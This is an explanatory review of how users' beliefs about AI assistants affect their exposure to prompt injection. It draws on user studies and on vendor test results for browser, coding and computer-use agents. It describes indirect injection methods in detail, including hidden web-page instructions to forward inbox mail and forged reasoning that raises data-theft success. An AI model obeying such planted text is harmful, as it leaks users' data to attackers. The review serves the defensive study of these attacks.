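# How users' mental models of AI assistants affect their security behaviour and exposure to prompt injection

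## What is prompt injection, and what is a mental model?

Prompt injection is an attack in which text from an outsider makes an AI system follow the outsider's instructions. Assistants that read web pages, emails and files for their users are vulnerable because anyone who can add text to that material can attempt an attack. A mental model is a person's beliefs about what a system is, how it behaves and what it protects them from. Users rely on these beliefs when they decide which accounts and files to connect to an assistant and which interface to use. The same assistant may be available through a chat window, a browser it can operate by itself, a coding tool and another company's app, and these interfaces have different safeguards against injected text.

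### One injection, step by step

Conversations with the first chatbots involved only one person and one program, but assistants now also pull in material from many other places. *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI's guide for its users, defines prompt injection as an attack in which someone other than the user or the AI misleads the model by planting malicious instructions in the conversation. OpenAI compares this to phishing, except that the attacker tries to fool the AI instead of a person.

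The name dates from 2022, and usage is loose. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* also applies it to users who talk a chatbot past its own rules. The kind that matters most for an assistant's user is indirect: the attacker never touches the assistant, and simply writes something that it will later process. David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the candidate. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.)

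A person who is logged in to their email asks a browser agent to summarise a web page about holiday lets. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in a sequence of text and predicts what comes next, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ordinary software around the model assembles that sequence, starting with the developer's standing instructions, followed by the user's request. The model then outputs a command to fetch the page. The software carries it out and adds the page's text to the end of the sequence.

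Suppose a person asks an assistant to summarise a text that contains a hidden instruction, perhaps in white letters on a white background, to open the inbox and forward the latest message to a certain address. The model receives this instruction in the same stream as the request for a summary, with a label marking it as material from a tool, and predicts what comes next. If it predicts a summary, the attack has failed. If it predicts a command to open the inbox, the software carries it out, as it did the earlier command to fetch the text, in a browser session where the person is already logged in. To the mail service, this looks the same as the account's owner reading their own mail. The person may well receive the summary too.

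Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested a similar attack in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They asked an agent to summarise a web page on a computer where it could run commands and which held a file of secrets. The page hid a fake user command to upload the file. Across 100 attacks, the command alone succeeded in 0–2% of attempts against every model but one, for which the rate was 26%. A second version added a forged passage of reasoning, written to sound like the model's own, that justified obeying the command. It succeeded in 56–70% of attempts, depending on the model. The models date from 2025, so these percentages are a poor guide to current products. The researchers attribute the gap between the two versions to how models handle the labels.

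### Why a model cannot reliably separate data from instructions

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a field on a web form and the database runs it. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents separately, so that nothing in the form can run as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix. A database engine handles commands and data as different kinds of thing, but inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", and developers have to add any boundary between the user's request and the page's text on top of the model.

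Developers label each part of the sequence by its source and train models to give some labels more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering that does not create a hard security boundary.

Ye and colleagues studied how the labels affect models' internal activity. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five labels (system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, tool output) and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from that activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then tested it on text whose style didn't match its label. In one model, the classifier scored text that sounded like a user but carried the tool label as 88% user and 9% tool.

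Across 1,000 attempts to steal data through an agent, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. This is a correlation, but a rewording experiment makes it more plausible that the confusion helped the attacks succeed. When the researchers removed the borrowed style from their planted text but kept its argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

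It is unclear whether anyone can fix prompt injection. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate it the way programmers can mitigate SQL injection. Schneier on Security calls the problem unsolvable, but a few lines later says that nobody knows whether a model that takes trusted commands and untrusted input through one channel could ever be immune. The survey lists possible fixes for researchers to pursue, including data blocks that a model cannot execute and a separate policy program that decides which content may authorise an action.

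Companies combine partial defences against prompt injection. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to ignore injected instructions, scans for attacks in real time, checks links, and asks users to confirm consequential actions. The training applies in every product that uses the model, but other protections are specific to one product, such as the logged-out mode in Atlas, OpenAI's agentic browser. This is one reason the risk can differ between interfaces of the same assistant.

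### The confused deputy

Security engineers have long called a program in the agent's position a confused deputy, meaning a component that has more authority than the attacker and is tricked into using it on the attacker's behalf. The Schneier essay gives the example of a customer at a drive-through window who orders a cheeseburger, large fries and the contents of the cash drawer. The customer cannot open the drawer but the worker can, so the attack is to get the worker to open it. A human worker would refuse. In the holiday example, whoever wrote the web page has no password for the inbox and does not need one, because the agent already has access.

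An ordinary confused deputy is a bug that a programmer can fix. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable", so the task becomes limiting the damage. If an attacker can steer the agent, the worst case is whatever that attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under that rule, the agent would lose access to the inbox as soon as it opened the holiday page.

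In practice, much of this falls to the user. OpenAI advises people to browse in logged-out mode when a task needs no login, to give the agent narrow instructions (its example of a bad one is to review all emails and take whatever action is needed), and to read the details before approving an action. This advice is sensible but hard to put into practice, because the user has to know that being logged in is a risk even when the task is only reading. That is far from obvious to someone who thinks of a summary as a harmless request.

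### What people carry in their heads

The idea of a mental model is much older than AI assistants. Donald Norman (1983), in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, distinguished four things: the system itself, t; the conceptual model of it, C(t), an accurate and complete account that a designer or teacher devises; the user's mental model, M(t), which is what the person actually has in mind and acts on; and the researcher's reconstruction of that mental model, C(M(t)). A mental model need not be accurate, and in Norman's experience usually isn't, but it has to let the person predict the system's behaviour well enough to use it.

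Norman watched people use everyday machines, and his best evidence comes from calculators. People worked through arithmetic problems on three types of hand-held calculator while thinking aloud. Most had used several calculators before and mixed up their features. They pressed the CLEAR button repeatedly before each new problem, although only one of the three types needed clearing. One woman wrote a partial result on paper because she was afraid of wiping it from the machine's memory. From such cases Norman concluded that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people can "run" them in their heads only to a limited extent, and that the models lack firm boundaries, so people confuse similar devices. He also concluded that people keep habits they half know to be superstitious, and accept extra physical steps to save themselves thinking.

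Norman thought the habit of over-clearing was quite reasonable, since it takes little effort and gives the person one rule that works on every calculator. This kind of simplification is harder to justify with AI assistants. Someone who learns in a chat window that the worst outcome is a wrong answer, and then applies that rule to an agent with access to their email, underestimates the risk. Norman also held that the parts of a mental model should correspond to things the person can observe, but assistants give people very little to observe. The user may see the same ordinary summary whether a safeguard blocks an injection or the injection succeeds.

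*Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (Wash, 2010) applied the idea of mental models to security. It identified eight folk models among home computer users, four about viruses and other malware and four about the hackers who break into computers. People used these models to decide which security software to run and which expert advice to follow, and to justify ignoring the rest. Wash's account of botnets, networks of hijacked home computers that criminals use to attack third parties, seems most relevant to prompt injection. Botnets are hard to eliminate partly because they exploit gaps in the folk models. Many people take no steps against a threat that their model leaves out.

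*Too Much Knowledge?* (Wash and Rader, 2015), a later survey of US internet users, found that people with weakly held beliefs about viruses and hackers were the least likely to report taking protective action. But Wash and Rader reject the idea that people simply need more security education, because different beliefs are associated with different behaviour. The survey also relied on self-reports, which can overstate how well people protect themselves.

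### Knowing how to use it and knowing how it works

Researchers often divide mental models into functional ones, which cover how to use a system, and structural ones, which also cover how it works. Someone with a functional model of an assistant might think, "If I give it a link, it will summarise the page, and it will ask me before it sends an email." Someone with a structural model might think, "The page's text goes into the same input as my request, so whoever wrote the page may be able to steer what the assistant does next." Both models can be correct, but only the structural one gives the person a reason to log out of their accounts before asking for the summary.

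Evidence is mixed on whether structural models, meaning an understanding of how a system works, help users catch its mistakes. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control override its unsafe behaviour better than drivers who only know how to operate it. The paper's own experiment found the opposite pattern. In it, 48 people with little experience of AI writing tools wrote a cover letter under time pressure, with an assistant designed to sometimes offer ungrammatical suggestions. As one part of the design, some participants saw a video explaining how to use the tool, while others saw a version that also explained how it worked. Those who saw the fuller explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions, and their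 letters contained more grammatical errors.

Rismani and colleagues suspect that people who feel they understand a tool may trust it too much and check it less. The result deserves some caution because a pilot with eight people had pointed in the opposite direction, with errors in 22% of the suggestions that the functional group accepted and 11% in the structural group. The experiment also used grammar errors that nobody had tried to make convincing, so its result may not apply to hijacked agents. Still, it gives some reason not to assume that a better explanation produces a more careful user.

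The wider research is extensive but of limited help here. Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 empirical studies that drew out people's mental models of AI systems, and found the concept fragmented and the methods diverse. Some studies evaluate one system, while others examine what people believe about a whole class of AI. A question about one assistant behind several interfaces fits neither aim well. They also found that the functional and structural categories do not cover everything researchers look for, because some studies treat people's understanding as a matter of analogy or human likeness. For example, a user who thinks of an assistant as a discreet secretary has a mental model with consequences for security, even though it contains no claim about software.

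People's mental models are harder to measure when the AI is an agent. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, points out that agents are opaque, adapt over time and increasingly act across a person's files, applications and the web. Researchers have tried interviews, thinking aloud, prediction tests and drawing, but each method assumes something different about what a mental model is, so the results are difficult to compare. For example, an interview can bring out a belief that the person never acts on, and a prediction test may reveal one that they could not have put into words.

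### From a belief to an attack

Sanchez and colleagues give a hypothetical example involving .gitignore, a list that tells the version-control tool Git which files to leave out of a project's shared history. The list often includes files containing passwords and keys. A programmer might assume that a coding agent cannot read the listed files, and so unintentionally send sensitive data to the company that runs the agent. The example involves no attacker, but adding one separates three links between what people believe and what happens to them.

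Users' beliefs can affect which tool they choose and how much access they give it. The programmer thinks the secrets are out of reach, so they pick a coding agent over a chat window and give it standing access to the whole project folder. Interviews and surveys can show that people hold such beliefs, but showing that the beliefs cause the choice requires an experiment, or at least a record of what people did, because habit, convenience or an employer's rules could lead to the same choice.

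Another link is between the user's choice and their exposure. When the agent reads a web page or file with planted instructions, the secrets come within an attacker's reach, as they did in the test that Ye and colleagues ran. Researchers test this link by attacking the same assistant through different interfaces and with different permissions. These tests need no human participants, so they cannot show what real users believe or would have chosen.

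The remaining link is between what users believe about an agent and whether they notice an attack. If the hijacked agent asks for permission to run a command that touches the secrets file, a programmer who is sure that the agent cannot open that file may assume the request is routine and approve it. Testing this requires staging a hijack in front of people and seeing who notices. The cover-letter experiment used roughly this design, but with grammatical errors instead of an attack.

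No study appears to have tracked the same people's beliefs, their choice of interface or access, and whether an attack then succeeded. The case that mental models affect exposure to prompt injection therefore rests on combining separate studies, with different participants and often different assistants. Strong evidence for one link between beliefs, choices and outcomes cannot make up for weak evidence for another.

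## Do people see an assistant as one thing or as several?

Someone who has used ChatGPT in a chat window for a year and then opens the Atlas browser will probably feel that they are dealing with the same assistant. Whether they are right depends on whether they mean that the same language model writes the answers, that the same company runs the service and receives their data, or that the same safeguards protect them. One of these can be true without the others. A travel company's app may use the same OpenAI model as ChatGPT, but a different company runs the app and many of the safeguards are different. Atlas and the chat window come from the same company, but one safeguard, the logged-out mode, is a feature of the browser.

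Users' beliefs about safeguards matter most for prompt injection. Some protections are part of the product rather than the model, so a person can be right about the model and the company and still rely on a protection that the interface lacks. Most of the research concerns beliefs about companies, and a little concerns beliefs about models. Nobody seems to have asked people directly whether two interfaces of one assistant have the same safeguards.

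*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI companions with a physical form, suggests why people might misjudge whether an assistant is the same one as before. It distinguishes what a system technically keeps when it changes, what evidence of this reaches the user, and the user's judgement that it is still the same agent. That judgement depends on the evidence, and users can easily notice a name, a voice or a remembered conversation but usually not a safeguard.

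### Four pictures of a hotel booking

*Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of where people draw the boundaries between an assistant and the services it uses. The researchers interviewed 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, about Gemini and ChatGPT. Google's Gemini searched for hotels through Google Hotels, and ChatGPT did so through a plugin (an add-on that connects the chatbot to an outside service) from the travel company Expedia. The researchers call Gemini and Google Hotels a first-party ecosystem, because one company makes both, and ChatGPT and the Expedia plugin a third-party ecosystem.

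Each participant tried to book a hotel in New York with both assistants, and the researchers varied which came first. They supplied the account, the prompts and a sheet of invented personal details, and stopped participants just before submission. The assistants were unreliable at the time, so the researchers used a screenshot of a successful Gemini booking to show how the task would have ended. Participants then drew the path their data had taken and explained the drawing aloud, naming each party and what it did.

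Wang and colleagues sorted the results into four mental models. These differ in which parties people see as separate and in whether their trust in the company extends to its chatbot.

| Mental model | Parties involved | Does trust in the company carry over to the chatbot? | Held for Gemini | Held for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key Player | User, chatbot, parent company | No | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | User, chatbot, parent company, plugin | Yes, although they are separate | 4 | 0 |
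| Representation | User, company and chatbot as one, sometimes a plugin | Yes, because they are the same thing | 4 | 0 |
| Agent | User, chatbot, plugin | The company does not appear | 9 | 21 |

In the Key Player model, the chatbot itself collects the person's details, gets what it needs from the parent company and completes the booking. One participant who worked in IT thought that Google had stricter rules for personal information than Gemini did, and guessed that his details would be safer in a Google database than with the chatbot.

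People with the Medium model saw the chatbot as an interface to the company. They thought Gemini passed their details to Google, and Google arranged the booking. One woman thought the riskiest step in her drawing was typing her card number into the chatbot, but she believed sharing it would be safe because she trusted Google as a big company. She still talked about Gemini and Google as two things.

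The Representation model removes that boundary. One participant with this model saw Google and Gemini as "one and the same", and thought he was dealing only with that entity and the hotel. This belief did not always make people more trusting. A healthcare worker was fairly relaxed about sharing payment details because Gemini was Google and she knew Google, while a student who also equated the two refused to share his because of Google's record on privacy.

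In the Agent model, the chatbot passes a request to the booking service and returns the answer. The model leaves out the company that runs the chatbot. All 21 participants described ChatGPT this way, leaving out OpenAI.

The study therefore measured whether participants saw the chatbot as part of the company behind it. Only four people fully merged Gemini with Google, though another four extended their trust in Google to Gemini. The study did not examine whether participants thought different products ran on the same model, and each participant used each assistant through a single interface. The IT worker's remark about stricter rules at Google comes closest to a belief about safeguards, but it concerns the storage of personal data.

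### Why people worried less about ChatGPT

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had privacy concerns about ChatGPT. (One passage in the paper gives 14 of 15 for Gemini, but the paper's participant table supports 20 of 21.) The result surprised the researchers because earlier work on privacy had generally found more trust in first-party systems.

They attribute this to ChatGPT giving people more information to reason from. The Expedia icon appeared during the search, so participants could see that another company was involved, and they already knew what Expedia does. Finding a hotel this way also resembled finding Expedia through a search engine. Gemini displayed a Google Hotels icon too, but most people did not notice it or thought it was part of Google. The IT worker said he understood what happened when he accepted cookies on a website, but that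 with Gemini his information went into a "black box".

Wang and colleagues consider all four mental models incomplete or inaccurate, and they warn against assuming that a simple model is a correct one. People with the Agent model worry less partly because their model includes fewer parties to worry about. The company running the chatbot is one of the parties it leaves out.

The simpler model also probably doesn't explain most of the difference in trust. Nine participants held the Agent model for both assistants, but eight of them had concerns about Gemini and only three had concerns about ChatGPT. Their model was the same for both, at least as the researchers classified it, so something else must explain the difference.

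The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini may come from their brands, since several participants associated Google with advertising and data collection. It may also come from the task. ChatGPT could not complete a booking at the time, so it gave people a link and they would have finished on Expedia's site, while Gemini appeared to book the room itself. Six participants thought ChatGPT did not need a privacy notice because it had not asked them for sensitive information. It seems reasonable to worry less about an assistant that sends you to a familiar website to pay.

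The same reasoning does not work for prompt injection. Expedia's reputation may be a good reason to trust it with card details, but it is little help in judging whether someone has hidden an instruction in a hotel description that the assistant will read. Some participants described how such text reaches the assistant. An IT manager, for example, traced his query from Gemini to Google Hotels and the results back again, and an injected instruction would arrive with those results. But the interviewers asked where people's data went and who used it, so we can't know from the study whether anyone saw the returned text as a possible source of commands.

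The study also has more ordinary limits, including a small, American sample. Most of the interviews took place when Gemini was still called Bard, and both companies have since changed their products. Expedia was the only outside service, and participants might have trusted a less familiar one less. Participants followed set prompts and typed invented details, so the study provides little evidence of what they would choose to share. The researchers found no strong link between people's mental models and the privacy notices they wanted, but 21 interviews were probably too few to detect a modest one.

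The drawing exercise may also have made people's beliefs look more definite than they were. The interviewers asked which "entities" took part, and someone who has never thought about this will still draw an answer. *PrivWeb* (2025) includes interviews about agents that operate web pages, and the beliefs it reports are less definite. Many participants had no clear idea what the agent collected or shared, and one was unsure what it sent to third parties. Some wrongly believed that it could collect internal company files stored on their laptops.

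### When nothing marks the boundary

Expedia's logo showed people that a second company was involved, but Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, gave no similar cue in 2019. Outside developers had built more than 47,000 "skills", or voice apps, and Alexa used the same voice for these as for Amazon's own.

In *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?*, Major, Huang and colleagues (2019) surveyed 237 people, 62.4% of whom agreed that Amazon programs everything Alexa says. Among Alexa owners, the figure was 68.9%. The researchers then showed a video in which a user tells a bedtime-story skill his name. The skill represented a third-party skill, so both Amazon and the skill's developer would have received the name. But 41.4% of respondents thought that only Amazon would know it, as did 56.1% of the 41 people who had owned a device for at least a year and used it several times a day.

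Frequent users did better than respondents overall on another video, which showed someone adding a rubber ball to an Amazon shopping cart. The right answer was "only Amazon", and 65.9% of frequent users chose it, compared with 46.8% of all respondents. This complicates the conclusion that experience made people worse at understanding Alexa. Regular use seems to have taught people that everything on the device is Amazon's, a rule that works only for Amazon's own functions. The calculator users in Norman's study similarly applied one habit to every machine.

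The next part of the survey is more worrying, because the researchers first explained what third-party skills are and excluded people who failed checks on the explanation. Participants then judged whether a clip showed a built-in function or a third-party skill. Only a third recognised a baseball-scores skill as third-party. Only 3.0% recognised a fake parental-controls skill that the researchers had built, even though Alexa could not change parental controls by voice. 88.6% believed that a fake message about a lost Wi-Fi connection came from the system. Asked why, some people said that the function made sense or that the message sounded real. One claimed to have heard it before, which was impossible.

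People can learn that several companies are involved in an assistant and still be unable to tell which one they are dealing with. However, 88.6% of participants correctly thought they could not change their Amazon password by speaking to Alexa. Major and colleagues take this as a sign that people can learn an assistant's limits.

The survey gives good evidence about the "same company" belief, though its respondents were students and online workers with degrees, and they judged recordings of someone else's conversations. It also concerns a voice-controlled device, whereas a chat window or browser has room for logos and labels. But Gemini's unnoticed hotel icon suggests a label may not help much when it carries the same brand as everything around it.

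The survey did not cover whether people expected Amazon to protect them from a bad skill. That is a separate question, because a company can host an outside service without extending all its protections to it. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) examined one example, GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT that outside developers can offer within it. OpenAI let users delete their data, but deletion might not cover data that a GPT had already sent to its developer's servers. OpenAI also left developers to design the permission requests for what their GPTs did, and did not necessarily review those requests. A user could therefore lose a safeguard by choosing a different GPT, even while staying on the same website under the same brand.

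### One name for several products

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for the assistants in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, and for a separate chatbot that it used to call Business Chat. The National Advertising Division (2025), a self-regulatory body of the US advertising industry, considered whether customers would understand how the chatbot differs from the other assistants. Copilot in Word can create a Word document, and Copilot in PowerPoint can create slides. Business Chat could only produce text, which the user had to copy into Word or PowerPoint.

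The division concluded that consumers "would not necessarily understand the differences". It based this on the shared name and the context of Microsoft's claims, which included words such as "seamlessly". It recommended that Microsoft clearly disclose the chatbot's limits. Microsoft disagreed with the conclusions about its phrasing but agreed to follow the recommendations. By then it had renamed Business Chat "Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat", which made the shared name even more prominent.

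The decision is weak evidence about users' beliefs. Microsoft's limited customer feedback showed no confusion between the chatbot and the Office assistants. When the division lacks reliable evidence of how consumers read an advertisement, it puts itself in their place. Its conclusion that one name can hide differences in what the products can do is an informed opinion. It does not establish what customers believed about the model, the company or the safeguards.

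Confusion about safeguards may also last longer than confusion about functions. A person who asks Business Chat for a slide deck finds out immediately that it cannot make one. But someone who wrongly assumes that a browser agent has the same protections as a chat window may use it for months without learning otherwise, because most of the pages it reads contain no attack.

Some users recognise that more than one company may be behind an assistant's brand name. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes a user who worried that OpenAI could "pump all that juicy data to Microsoft" and tie it to their device. Whether or not the fear was accurate, this user clearly had two companies in mind.

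### The character and the platform

People who use chatbots as friends or romantic partners often have a different idea of what counts as the same assistant. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied posts on five Reddit forums about losing or leaving an AI companion. They started with about 308,000 posts, used a language model to find some 87,000 that seemed relevant, and analysed roughly 800 by hand.

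Many of the writers separated the companion from the platform it ran on. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote, naming another companion service. Others saved chat logs, memories and personality descriptions so that they could move the companion's "essence" to a new service. Some also separated the companion from the model. When the chatbot gave a bland or cautious reply, they thought the standard model had interrupted their partner.

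These users saw the character as staying the same, even though the company, model and safeguards might all change. A small minority disagreed. One pointed out that each numbered version of ChatGPT was "literally a different neural network", and concluded that companions on the new version would have the old memories but would not be the same beings. This is the clearest example in these studies of someone reasoning about whether the model is the same.

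People also talk about safeguards in the posts, which they rarely do in the hotel interviews. When an update changed how a companion behaved, users often blamed the platform. They described companions as trapped behind a safety layer and asked for ways around the restrictions. Some moved their conversation histories to another service. So at least some people notice that safeguards change over time and try to escape them. But these safeguards restricted what the chatbot could say, and a person may know a lot about such restrictions without knowing how well a service resists injected instructions.

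Poonsiriwong and colleagues cannot say how common these beliefs are among users in general, because they chose posts that described a disruption, and people who post about a lost companion are likely to be unusually attached to it. Someone who uses an assistant to summarise invoices may never think of it as a character.

Ordinary users may still show a milder version of the effect. *Migratable AI* (2020) describes an experiment that moved a conversational assistant from one device to another and varied whether its identity and its information moved too. Participants rated the assistant highest on trust, competence, likability and social presence when both moved. This gives companies a reason to make all their interfaces feel like one assistant, and users would trust it more whether or not the new device had the same safeguards. The experiment measured participants' impressions and did not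 test whether they would give the assistant more access.

### What people know about hidden instructions

Services differ in their system prompts, which are the developer's standing instructions to the model and are largely hidden from users. The company that makes a model can write one, and a company that builds an app on that model can add its own. Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts from public sources. Most came from community repositories, so the collection shows the variety of prompts better than it shows what any product currently uses.

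The prompts covered similar topics but differed in emphasis. Instructions about the assistant's tools and operating environment appeared in more than 40% of prompts for general-purpose systems, and about half as often in prompts for single-purpose chatbots. Prompts can also change quickly. In July 2025, xAI edited the instructions for its Ask Grok function several times within a week.

Neumann and colleagues then surveyed users and analysed 109 responses. Of these respondents, 43.1% knew that system prompts existed, 45% had suspected it, and 11.9% were unaware of them. Awareness in the wider public may well be lower, since 44% of the respondents used AI at least daily. Some respondents may also have said they had suspected it only because the idea sounded obvious once the survey mentioned it.

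Still, the figures suggest that many users know there is something between them and the model. The figures do not show whether users know that it differs between services. A person can know that ChatGPT has hidden instructions and still assume that every app built on the same model has the same ones. The awareness question covered only the existence of system prompts, so it did not directly measure any of the three "same" beliefs.

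Most respondents (89%) wanted transparency about system prompts, either in general or in certain situations. When they chose particular topics to see, they picked compliance, safety and security most often (20.5% of selections) and deployment and operation least often (7.6%). But deployment and operation includes the tools an assistant can use, which largely determine how much damage an attacker could do by hijacking it. The category's dull label may partly explain the low interest, and respondents would probably have been more interested if asked whether the assistant can send email from their account.

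A user who read the whole system prompt would still learn only part of what protects them, because other safeguards are in the software around the model. To find out what people believe about these safeguards, researchers could show them the same assistant in a chat window, a browser and another company's app, and ask how well each would resist an instruction hidden in a web page. They would need to distinguish people who wrongly believe that all three have the same safeguards from people who have never thought about it, because both groups may behave in the same way but only the first has a mistaken belief that researchers can describe and perhaps correct.

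## How much does the risk differ between the interfaces of one assistant?

The same model can resist injected text well in one product and badly in another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the company's tests of its new model, gives an example from an older one, Claude Opus 4.8. When Opus 4.8 worked in a browser with only its training to protect it, attacks hidden in web pages succeeded in 31.5% of attempts. When Anthropic added the safeguards from its browser products, the figure fell to 0.08%.

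Tests like this cover only the link between a user's choice of interface and their exposure to attack.

### Where the safeguards sit

Suppose the web page about holiday lets contains a hidden instruction to open the user's inbox and forward a message. Several protections, most of them outside the model, could stop the attack at different points.

Some restrictions apply before the agent has read anything. An agent using a logged-out browser, for example, can't open the user's inbox. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes an agent with a remote browser, connections to services such as Google Drive, and a terminal where it can run code. OpenAI gave the terminal only limited network access, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to get data out. These restrictions work even when an attack has fooled the agent, but they also limit what it can do for its user.

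When the agent fetches the page, separate software can inspect the text before the model acts on it. Anthropic does this with prompt injection probes, which flag content that looks like an injected instruction. Microsoft has detection software called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, and uses a technique called spotlighting to isolate untrusted input.

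The model then reads the page, which is when its training matters most. The system prompt can also help, for example by telling the model to treat web pages only as information. A company can use the same trained model in all its products, but system prompts differ between them. Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic publishes the prompts for the Claude website and mobile apps, but not for its coding agent, Claude Code, or for Claude Cowork, an agent that can operate a browser. A hijack could probably do the most damage in those two agents.

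If the attack makes the model output a command to open the inbox, a classifier can still block that command. In auto mode, a setting in which the classifier decides whether to approve actions, Anthropic combines this check with the probes. An attack then has to get past both the probes, which examine the model's input, and the classifier, which examines its output.

Products differ in which of these protections they have. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, says that Claude Cowork always runs the probes. It also says that Anthropic runs them in "many" of its products, which suggests that some do not have them. Auto mode is the default in Claude Code and is available in every product that uses Anthropic's connection to the Chrome browser. An outside company that builds an app on a Claude model benefits from the training but may have to supply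 the other protections itself.

### The same models in three interfaces

Anthropic tests its models in coding environments, in computer use (where the agent operates windows and buttons on a screen) and in a browser. In each setting, it attacks the model with and without product safeguards. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded in the June 2026 tests. All the figures are for models using extended thinking, meaning they reason at length before answering. Some of the figures for models without extended thinking were wrong because a configuration error had left it switched on.

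| Model | Coding: alone | Coding: safeguards | Computer use: alone | Computer use: safeguards | Browser: alone | Browser: safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 7.14% | 5.11% | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.82% | 0.46% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 2.25% | 1.46% | 0.93% | 0% |

Without the safeguards, the attack success rate for Opus 4.8 was more than four times as high in the browser as in either coding or computer use. With them, the rate was lowest in the browser and highest in computer use. The safeguards cut the rate by 99.7% in the browser and 70% in coding, but by only 28% in computer use.

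Anthropic points out that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry an attack on a browser agent, and that the agent can do many things an attacker would want, such as filling in forms and downloading files. A user who has heard this might give the same job to a computer-use agent instead. On these figures, the added safeguards could be much less effective there.

The results for Mythos 5 show how a single score for a model can mislead. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded in coding and computer use, but nearly a third succeeded in the browser without safeguards.

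The attacks' success rate against Sonnet 5 in the browser was only 0.93% before Anthropic added any safeguards. Training can therefore provide much of the protection that Opus 4.8 needs from the product. Sonnet 5 is generally the less capable of the two, so people who pick the most capable model are not necessarily picking the most resistant one. In an app with no browser safeguards of its own, using Opus 4.8 instead of Sonnet 5 would make the success rate of these attacks about 34 times as high.

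With safeguards on, 2.09% of attack attempts against Opus 4.8 in coding scenarios succeeded, which is the more relevant figure for an attacker with a single chance. For an attacker who can keep trying, it is more relevant that at least one attempt succeeded in 15 of the 40 scenarios.

VentureBeat reports results from Anthropic's February 2026 tests of an earlier model, Opus 4.6. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed, even without safeguards. In computer use without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 200 attempts produced at least one success 78.6% of the time. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, ten attempts would be enough for an 86% chance of success, so the attacks must have failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. Safeguards lowered the figure for 200 attempts to 57.1%.

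### Why the interfaces cannot be ranked

The tests in the table differ in almost every respect, so the browser's better results do not show that it is the safest way to use Claude.

| | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 | 129 |
| Attempts per scenario | 200 | 200 | 10 |
| Source of attacks | Automated attacker that practised on earlier models | Automated attacker that practised on the test scenarios | Professional human attackers |
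| Added safeguards | Probes | Probes | Probes and a check on actions |

The automated attacker is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan that gets better at finding weaknesses with repeated attempts. In coding and computer use, it had 20 times as many attempts at each scenario as the human attackers had in the browser. This gave it many more chances to succeed at least once, so the numbers of broken scenarios, like the percentages, are not comparable. The safeguards also differ, because the browser tests included the check on outgoing actions. That check may account for part of the much larger improvement in the browser.

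Anthropic also chose browser environments in which the agent always encounters the attack. On the real web, an agent might finish its task without reaching the part of the page that contains the injected instruction, so the figures for unprotected models are higher than they would be in ordinary browsing.

The browser test may also make the protected figures look better than they should. In September, Anthropic explained that the attacks came from testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and that it had then applied them to newer ones. The attackers therefore do not seem to have had a chance to adjust to the newer models or to auto mode. In the same document, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, which seems to apply to this test. Anthropic called the test "adaptive" in June and July but dropped the word in September.

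In an earlier test of its Chrome extension, Anthropic used an attacker that could try and combine many known techniques. PYMNTS reports a 1% success rate and describes this as a meaningful risk. The models and safeguards have changed since, but the result suggests that a more flexible attacker could get past some protections that stop a fixed set of attacks.

The true success rate could be above zero even where the test recorded no successes. The test involved 1,290 attempts, ten for each of 129 scenarios. If these were independent, zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.23%, at 95% confidence. Attempts within a scenario resemble one another, so the real uncertainty is larger.

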